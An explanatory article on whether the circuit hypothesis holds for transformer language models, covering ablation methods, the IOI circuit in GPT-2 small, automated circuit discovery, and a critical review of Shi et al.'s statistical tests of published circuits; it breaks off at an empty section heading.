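# Does the Circuit Hypothesis Hold for Transformer Language Models?

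## What a circuit is and what the circuit hypothesis claims

The circuit hypothesis is the claim that a language model carries out each of its abilities mainly through a small part of its network, called the circuit for that ability. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. If the claim is true, a researcher studying how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence can ignore nearly all of the model and study a few dozen components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the claim into statistical tests. Its evidence, like most evidence on the question, comes from models that are tiny by today's standards. The most commonly used is GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

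### How a transformer becomes a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Two kinds of component then update these vectors, layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key from every position up to that point, and brings in information from the positions whose keys match best. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

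All these components add to the same vectors, and the idea of a circuit in a transformer rests on that. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on it. No head or MLP layer replaces the vector at a position. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream: the original vector plus the output of every component so far. It does no processing of its own. A component's input is therefore a sum in which every earlier component has its own term. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

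$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the original vector and $f_i$ is whatever the component computes.

Because the terms stay separate, we can draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, and an edge from $j$ to $i$ stands for the term $y_j$ in the input of $i$. Edges run to every later layer, not just the next one. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers with 12 heads each, yet Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. The choice of nodes is a convention, and it can affect how small a circuit looks. Some researchers use whole layers as nodes, and others use single neurons.

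### Circuits, complements and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph that researchers think produces one behaviour. It consists of a set of edges and the nodes they connect, and it leads from the input to the output. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement.

A subgraph can't run by itself because each head's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If the circuit leaves most of those components out, researchers have to replace their outputs with something else. Ablation means replacing an internal signal during a run, and researchers use three main kinds. Zero ablation, the simplest, replaces the signal with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. Mean ablation uses the average signal over a set of prompts. Resampling ablation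 uses the signal from a run on one other prompt, usually a "corrupted" version of the first that differs in a detail that determines the answer. For example, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is".

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. In the cabinet sentences, ablation removes the subject's number but keeps the sentence structure. The circuit therefore doesn't have to supply the structure, and a good score shows only that it can supply the information that was removed.

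Activation patching is the general name for swapping a signal from one run into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three passes through the model: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a third that repeats one of these with a single component's signal taken from the other. Putting a corrupted signal into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and is the same operation as resampling ablation. Putting a clean signal into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient.

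To run a circuit with resampling ablation, one feeds the model the clean prompt and lets every edge outside the circuit carry the signal from the corrupted one. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ equals 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, then the input to node $v$ is

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

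Running a circuit that contains every edge is the same as the ordinary clean run, and running one with no edges is the same as the corrupted run. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's on the task. The opposite experiment, called a knock-out, ablates the circuit and runs only the rest of the model.

### From curve detectors to induction heads

The word "circuit" entered the field through work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first is that networks have features, such as curve detectors, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. The second is that the weights between features form circuits that people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits turn up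 in different networks. One of their circuits builds a curve detector out of simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Those with a similar orientation excite it at each point along the arc, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Another circuit has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, and merges them later.

Olah and colleagues favored small subgraphs because claims about them are falsifiable. If you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They did not claim that each ability of a network has its own small circuit, and they said they had only anecdotal evidence for their third claim. The circuit hypothesis about language models is stronger than any claim in that essay.

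Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main finding was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should continue with "ley". If "Durs" and "ley" are the two tokens of the surname, a previous-token head in an early layer adds to the residual stream at the first "ley" the information that the preceding token was "Durs". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "Durs" matches the key at the first "ley", because that key contains information about the preceding token. The head then copies "ley" to the output.

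This mechanism needs two heads in different layers, because the second uses the first head's output, so a one-layer model cannot implement it. Elhage and colleagues also tested their induction heads on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

### The IOI circuit

The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places induction heads and the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) among the first work to extend the programme from vision to language. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the IOI circuit by hand in GPT-2 small and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It remains the standard test case, and much of the later argument about circuits is about this one.

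The task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences and gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, do roughly this. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

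| Group | Heads | Acts at, attends to | What the group does, on Wang and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John", first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John", "went" | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
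| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to", second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to", "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to", "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to", differs by head | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

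Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, using a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's signal only along chosen paths, and found the three name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they simulated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

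Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads pass on two signals, which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal alone, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Three heads in those two groups (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns than the others, and their roles are less certain.

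The last two groups fit the simple procedure badly. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer, and ablating both raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, well above the whole model's. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. They found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over, a phenomenon known as self-repair. Even 10.7 switched to supporting the right answer. The group of eight backup heads is somewhat arbitrary, since it includes every head that passed a 2% effect threshold and wasn't already in another group. Four of them behave much like name movers. Of the other four, 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John"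 and writes against it.

The circuit contains no MLP layers either, though Wang and colleagues left them running throughout. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads need MLP layers that the circuit diagram leaves out to do the task.

They proposed three criteria for judging the circuit. In these criteria, $M$ is the model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference when everything outside a given set of heads is mean-ablated. The means used for ablation come from sentences built on the same templates but with three different names, so no name repeats.

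A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, and the often repeated figure of 87% is the remainder.

Completeness is a stricter criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike after any subset $K$ of the circuit is removed from both. That is, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$. There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing. They acknowledge that it fails this criterion.

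A circuit is minimal if, for each head in it, removing that head has a noticeable effect once some set of the other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed this test, though the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also built a naive 13-head circuit with no backup or negative heads and only the clearest of the duplicate token and induction heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but ablating whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

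### How algorithms search for circuits

Finding circuits by hand is slow, and by 2023 researchers had begun to automate it. Conmy and colleagues divide the manual workflow into three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choosing the graph, and patching repeatedly until only the necessary edges remain. Automated discovery methods handle the third step.

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time. If ablating an edge increases the distance between the output distribution and the full model's by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes that edge permanently. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.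 The result depends on $\tau$, the corrupted prompts and, in one of their cases, the order in which the algorithm visits the edges.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges together from two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean signals by the gradient of the metric, and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest scores. This linear approximation is rough. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), though EAP recovered the known circuits better overall than ACDC did.

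EAP can give a very important edge a score near zero when the metric is flat around the clean prompt, because the gradient there is close to zero. EAP-IG, introduced by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the line between the corrupted and clean inputs. On the tasks they tested, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

Edge Pruning optimizes all the edges together instead of scoring them one by one. Bhaskar and colleagues give each edge a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted signals. They adjust the masks by gradient descent to match the full model with as few edges as possible, then round each mask so that its edge is either kept or removed. On the harder version of the IOI task, this gave circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. They also ran the method on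 CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, and it kept 0.04% of the edges.

### Six claims in one

When someone says that a model does a task through a certain circuit, they may mean any of six things.

- Sufficiency: with its complement ablated, the circuit does the task about as well as the full model.
- Coverage of inputs: it does so on every input of the task, not just on average.
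- Localisation: the ability sits in the circuit, so a knock-out destroys it.
- Uniqueness: no other circuit of similar size would do as well.
- Stability: a discovery method returns the same circuit when prompts, random seeds or settings change slightly.
- A correct account: what researchers say each part does is what it does.

All six mean little without the word "small", because the whole model is trivially sufficient and trivially contains the ability. They are also independent enough that evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

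In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either of them does. Each circuit is sufficient but not unique, and ablating one leaves the ability intact, so localisation fails too. The backup name movers suggest that something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Localisation can also hold, in a sense, without sufficiency. Ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is enough to reverse the sign of the IOI logit difference, but that layer could not do the task alone, because MLP layers cannot move a name from one position to another. Shi and colleagues report that one published circuit has no detectable spare edges but still does not match its model's performance.

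A circuit can score well on sufficiency without covering all the inputs. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 7 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half averages 3.5. This is almost exactly the full model's 3.56, so the circuit would score very well on Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure.

Stability depends on the method as much as on the model. A deterministic algorithm run twice on the same prompts returns the same circuit, even if many other circuits would also have worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on a copying task returned different sets of edges that carried out the same computation. Those circuits were neither unique nor stable at the level of edges, but the model may well have only one mechanism.

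Of the six, the correctness of the account is the hardest to judge from a score. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer. The explanation of the induction heads in the IOI circuit, for example, could easily have been wrong. Judging by what such heads do elsewhere, one would expect them to act at the second "John" and promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". Wang and colleagues concluded instead that the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". If they had assigned the induction heads their usual role, the circuit would still have contained the same 26 heads and scored the same 87%.

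## The statistical tests of Shi et al. and their results

A faithfulness score is hard to judge on its own. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit falls 13% short of GPT-2 small's logit difference, and it isn't obvious whether that is good or poor for 26 heads. Shi and colleagues designed tests that compare a circuit with two standards. The stricter is an ideal circuit, which performs the task just as the model does, contains everything the model needs for it, and has no unnecessary edges. The more lenient is a random circuit from the same model. They applied the tests to six published circuits, four of them from trained models.

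Each comparison is a hypothesis test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the circuit and the model do equally well", and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Failing to reject it is much weaker than confirming it, because a test on a small enough sample will almost never reject a null hypothesis, even a false one.

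The tests address sufficiency, localisation, and whether the circuit is as small as it could be. They do not determine whether the circuit is unique, whether a discovery method would find it again, or whether the published account of its parts is right.

### Tests against an ideal circuit

The equivalence test compares the circuit $C^*$ with the model $M$ one input at a time. Let $s$ be the task's score, which for IOI is the logit difference. On an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the circuit's lead over the model is

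$$\Delta(x,y) = s(C^*(x);y) - s(M(x);y)$$

If the two are equally good, each should come out ahead about half the time. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \Big|\,P\big(\Delta(X,Y) > 0\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big| < \epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit may beat the model on anything between 40% and 60% of inputs. If it wins on $k$ of $n$ inputs, the test statistic is $t = |k/n - 1/2|$. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this large when the true win rate is 0.6, at the edge of the tolerated range:

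$$p = \sum_{j:\ |j/n - 1/2|\ \ge\ t} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\; 0.4^{\,n-j}$$

A true rate of 0.4 gives the same answer, because the sum includes both tails.

Suppose a circuit beats the model on 1 of 10 inputs. Then $t = 0.4$, and the outcomes at least that far from an even split are 0, 1, 9 and 10 wins. Their probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0016, 0.0403 and 0.0060, so $p = 0.048$ and the circuit narrowly fails. With 2 wins out of 10, $p$ rises to 0.18 and the circuit passes, even though the model did at least as well on the other eight inputs.

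The independence test is about localisation. If the circuit does all the work, its complement $\overline{C^*}$ should have nothing relevant left, and its score on a prompt should carry no information about the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ s(\overline{C^*}(X);Y) \perp\!\!\!\perp s(M(X);Y)$$

where $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two values are, to map each set of scores into a space where curved relationships also show up as covariance. It then takes the squared size of that covariance, and a higher value means a stronger relationship.

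To test whether an HSIC value is larger than chance would produce, Shi et al. shuffle the model's scores among the prompts $B$ times, which breaks any real link, and recompute HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the true pairing. A low p-value means that knocking out the circuit left some task information in the rest of the model.

For minimality, they define the effect of an edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ as the average change in score when they remove it:

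$$\delta(e, C) = E\,\big|\,s(C(x),y) - s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|$$

An effect is large or small only by comparison with something, and the natural comparison is with edges that do nothing. Nobody knows which edges those are, so Shi and colleagues manufacture some. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, assume that the path is useless, and remove one of its new edges. Write $C^I$ for this inflated circuit and $e^I$ for the new edge. The null hypothesis for an edge $e^*$ of the original circuit is

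$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e^*, C^*) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > 0.9$$

The null hypothesis is that the edge matters more than 90% of the random edges do. Rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary, and one such edge is enough for the whole circuit to fail. In a circuit with hundreds of edges, some would look unnecessary by chance, so Shi et al. apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges they test.

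This standard is demanding. Shi et al. used 10,000 random edges for each of the two GPT-2 circuits, and with that many, an edge that mattered more than 88% of the random edges did would still count as unnecessary. The assumption that random paths are useless can also fail. Wang et al. knew that the IOI circuit was incomplete. A random path that restored part of what was missing would have a real effect and make the circuit's own edges look less important.

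### Tests against random circuits

The other two tests replace the ideal with a reference distribution of random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the graph from input to output and combining the paths until the circuit has the number of edges they want.

Their sufficiency test is weaker than the claim of the same name, because it only requires the circuit to be more faithful than most random ones. Let $F(M,C)$ be the average squared gap between the scores of the model and a circuit, so that lower is better. The null hypothesis is

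$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,C^*) < F(M,C^r)\big) \le 0.9$$

where $C^r$ is a random circuit. They draw 100 random circuits and apply a binomial test, which means the candidate must beat at least 96 of them. Making the random circuits larger makes the test harder, since a random circuit that contains most of the model should behave much like it.

Partial necessity is the corresponding test for knock-outs. Its null hypothesis is that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time:

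$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,\overline{C^*}) > F(M,\overline{C^r})\big) \le 0.9$$

The random circuits can come from the candidate's complement or from the whole model. Those from the whole model may share edges with the candidate, which makes the candidate harder to distinguish from them.

A circuit passes the two random-circuit tests if they reject the null hypothesis, but it passes the three ideal tests if they fail to reject it. Too little data therefore makes the random-circuit tests harder to pass and the ideal tests easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for equivalence and independence. It also applies to minimality, but the sample in that test consists of random edges, and drawing more of them takes only computing time.

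### The six circuits

Two of the circuits come from models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the circuits in advance. One model reverses a sequence (1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1). The other computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". Shi and colleagues tested reversal on only the six orderings of 1 2 3, and proportions on only 50 random four-character sequences.

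Conmy and colleagues found the Induction circuit in a two-layer, 8-head model with no MLPs. The circuit continues repeated text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. Its score is the log probability of the correct token. The data, also from their work, are 40 sequences of web text, each 300 tokens long.

The IOI circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found. Its corrupted prompts replace the names with three others, so "Mary", "John" and "John" might become "Sarah", "Jamie" and "April". The Greater-Than circuit, also from GPT-2 small, is Conmy and colleagues' simplified version of an earlier one. Its score is the probability the model gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. Its corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01, which removes the constraint on the end year.

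Heimersheim and Janiak described the Docstring circuit in 2023. It is part of a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code. The model has to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument. If the function takes "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the documentation has covered "load" and "size", the answer is "files". The score is the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names.

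Shi and colleagues used zero ablation for the Tracr and Induction circuits and resampling ablation for the other three.

### Results against the ideal

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | HSIC | p-value for independence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Always ties | Pass | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Always ties | Pass | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
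| Induction | 3% | Fail | 0.001 | 0.669 | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail | Conflicting reports |

Shi and colleagues report their results as ticks and crosses. A tick means that the circuit passed the test, but they wrongly state in the caption that it means the test rejected the null hypothesis. According to the appendix, a circuit passes the independence test when the test retains the null hypothesis, and the p-values confirm this. Induction has a tick with a p-value of 0.669, which cannot be a rejection, and IOI has a cross with a p-value of 0.01, which must be one. Shi and colleagues left the error in the version they published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

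No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues infer that all of them except IOI are much worse than the original model, but a sign test can't show that they are much worse, because it ignores the size of each difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail badly, while one that scored 3 logits too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the other half would pass. The IOI circuit's failure is therefore compatible with its average of 87%, even before allowing for the different kinds of ablation behind the two results.

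A circuit also fails if it beats the model too often. The appendix describes the test as checking whether the circuit wins at least half the time, but the formula is two-sided. For example, the IOI circuit without its negative name movers might fail because it does the task better than the model. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the model, including its flaws, but a failure doesn't always indicate a weak circuit.

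The two Tracr circuits pass by construction. They match their models exactly, so $\Delta$ is always zero and the circuits never win. A win rate of zero is as far from one half as possible, so the test, taken literally, would fail a perfect circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the sign test doesn't apply to these two circuits, but they describe the null hypothesis as true. As they wrote it, it is false because it doesn't account for ties.

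The test's result also depends on sample size, which Shi et al. don't report for IOI, Greater-Than or Docstring. If the IOI circuit's 24% were 6 wins out of 25, the p-value would be 0.074 and the circuit would have passed. At 12 wins out of 50, the p-value would be 0.013. The test did reject equivalence for IOI, so the sample must have been large enough, but a similar circuit tested on 25 sentences would have passed.

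Statisticians usually address this by swapping the hypotheses, so that a circuit passes only if there is evidence that it is equivalent. With 100 inputs, Shi and colleagues' test passes any circuit that wins between 32 and 68 times. If the null hypothesis were that the true rate lies outside the range from 40% to 60%, a circuit would need 49, 50 or 51 wins to pass. None of the four circuits would pass either version.

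### The independence verdicts

Induction is the only circuit from a trained model that passes the independence test, and its pass is less secure than the other circuits' failures. Induction, IOI and Docstring all have an HSIC of 0.001 to three decimal places, but IOI and Docstring fail. Greater-Than has a lower HSIC and fails with the lowest p-value of all. The test results therefore don't track the measured strength of the dependence.

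Rounding could account for some of this, since 0.001 stands for anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. HSIC values also depend on the kernel and the spread of the scores, so comparing them across tasks is risky. But the small sample is an obvious possible cause. With only 40 sequences, shuffling can more easily produce an HSIC of this size by chance, and the test could miss a real dependence. Shi and colleagues say they did not study the rate of such misses (Type II errors). A p-value of 0.669 therefore doesn't establish that the Induction circuit is better localised than the other three, though it may be.

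The independence test has a deeper problem that more data would not fix, which is that a complement can do the task even if its score is independent of the model's. If the complement of the IOI circuit had a logit difference of exactly 3.5 on every sentence, its score would be independent of the model's, and the circuit would pass even though the model could do the task perfectly without it. Conversely, a complement that always preferred the wrong name could make the circuit fail if it preferred that name slightly less on sentences where the model scores higher. The test also has no tolerance, unlike the equivalence test, so with enough prompts even a trace of dependence would count as a failure.

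The Tracr results add little support here. If the compiled models are exact, their error is zero on every input, and a constant is independent of everything, so any subgraph would have passed the independence test. The reported p-values of 1.000 would also be inconsistent with the algorithm as printed, which counts only shuffles with a strictly higher HSIC and so returns 0 if every shuffle ties.

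*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula that avoids this. It counts ties, and adds one to both the count and the number of random draws:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{draws with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}\}}{B+1}$$

If every draw ties, this gives exactly 1. Its smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so Greater-Than's reported 0.000 would become a small positive number. The verdict would almost certainly stay the same. A p-value that rounds to 0.01, as IOI's does, requires at least 67 shuffles, and if Greater-Than's test used at least that many, its corrected value would be about 0.015 or lower.

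### Spare edges

The Greater-Than and IOI circuits both contain unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effect. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. Their plots run to 234 removed edges for Greater-Than and 963 for IOI, so roughly 120 Greater-Than edges and 190 IOI edges are unnecessary.

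This experiment is more informative than the pass-or-fail result because it removes edges cumulatively. If two edges back each other up, each looks unnecessary when removed alone, although the circuit needs one of them. Removing both exposes this. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed instead of declining steadily, which Shi and colleagues connect with components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

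The surplus doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, which removed whole heads, because a head can be necessary even when many of the edges into it are not.

In their NeurIPS paper, Shi et al. report conflicting results for the Docstring circuit on the minimality test. In the main text, it passes. In the appendix, only the Induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of Docstring's edges differ significantly from the random ones. Shi et al. also concede in the main text that one can remove a few Docstring edges without affecting faithfulness. They explain that the random edges in this small model have effects close to zero, so even an edge that barely matters can have a larger effect. The circuit is therefore not minimal in the ordinary sense, whichever test result is correct.

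Failing the minimality test is also weak evidence against the circuit hypothesis. If half of the Greater-Than circuit is unnecessary, the model's ability is contained in a smaller subgraph than researchers had thought.

### Results against random circuits

The circuits do much better on the lenient tests. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits are significantly more faithful than random circuits that are 90% of the size of the full model. The Docstring and Induction circuits are more faithful than random circuits that are 30% of the size of their full models.

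The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size still leaves out a tenth of the model, and a large candidate circuit has many edges it could miss. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of the Greater-Than circuit's roughly 234 edges about twice in 100 billion draws, and all of Docstring's roughly 24 edges about 8% of the time. Random walks don't pick edges independently, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why one shouldn't use the two percentages to rank the circuits.

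To address this, Shi and colleagues test a prediction. If the circuit hypothesis holds, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate about as often as it contains the candidate. They plotted how often random circuits of each size contain each candidate, and compared this with how often the candidate is more faithful than they are. Induction and Docstring are more faithful than random circuits about equally often, but random circuits contain one more often than the other, and Induction fits the prediction better. This is a stronger reason to rank Induction first than its passing the independence test, because passing that test only means that the null hypothesis wasn't rejected.

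Outperforming random circuits of the same size is a weak test of a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran 160 statistical tests on how their circuits function, and only 38 were significant, but these included all six that used random baselines.

A random baseline can also mislead if the researcher doesn't control for size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often pairs of circuits lead to different claims about which parts of a model matter. Among circuits of equal size, the rate was 27% for circuits from discovery methods and 42% for random ones. With all sizes pooled, the rates were 73% and 68%, which made discovery look less stable than chance. The pooled comparison is misleading because a random draw of more than 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so the large random circuits all lead to the same claim.

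A more serious worry is that each of the four circuits came from a search, while the random ones did not. Researchers usually judged candidates by how well they reproduced the model. The best of many candidates will tend to beat a random draw even if the search has merely fitted quirks of the prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when a method scans many candidates and refines them as it goes. A fairer comparison would put the random alternative through the same search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the interpretability method on randomised models and scoring the resulting explanations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its own selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. It notes that even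 a result that beats this baseline establishes neither minimality nor uniqueness.

### When removing everything hurts less

All four circuits from trained models passed the partial necessity test when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from each circuit's complement, so the tested circuits' edges matter more to the task than edges elsewhere. When they drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model, Induction, IOI and Greater-Than still passed, but Docstring failed.

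Shi et al. then made the random circuits larger, expecting that knocking out a large enough one would do more damage than knocking out the candidate circuit. This never happened for IOI or Greater-Than, where even knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit alone.

This seemingly impossible result follows from resampling ablation. Knocking out the whole model this way is the same as running it on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", neither name should be much more likely than the other, and the logit difference should be near zero. Knocking out only the circuit leaves the rest of the model with signals from the real sentence. If those signals make "John" more likely than "Mary", the logit difference turns negative, which is further from the model's usual 3.56 than zero is. With zero ablation the pattern disappeared,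 and the candidate circuit's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit cannot be judged by knock-out damage alone, since that damage partly reflects artefacts of the dataset.

Zero is also not always the right baseline for a complement's score. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, measured the faithfulness of complements on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge. The complements scored around 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as random circuits, so these scores are not by themselves evidence that part of the ability survived the knock-out.

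### What a failed test rules out

Shi and colleagues conclude that existing circuits do not strictly match the ideal but are far from random subnetworks. The evidence supports both claims but leaves a wide range of possibilities between them, because a circuit can be much better than a random collection of edges and still leave out much of what the model does.

The tests also evaluate particular circuits rather than the hypothesis itself. The IOI circuit's failure on equivalence shows that Wang and colleagues' 26 heads don't reproduce the model, but another small circuit might. A failure would count against the hypothesis only if it persisted after a serious search for a better circuit, and Shi and colleagues deliberately designed their tests to require no search. They regard the failures as room for improvement. The surplus edges in the Greater-Than and IOI circuits show that these circuits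 could be smaller, but not that they could be more faithful.

Shi et al. list several limitations of their work. The ideal tests are stringent, while the flexible ones are sensitive to how one measures circuit size and need a carefully chosen null hypothesis. They also warn that researchers could try variations of a test until a circuit passes, and that a pass could give developers confidence in a faulty account of a model. Finally, they tested each circuit only in the setup its discoverers had used, with the same prompts, metric and kind of ablation, although their own checks had shown that changing the setup changes the results.

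## Does the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour?

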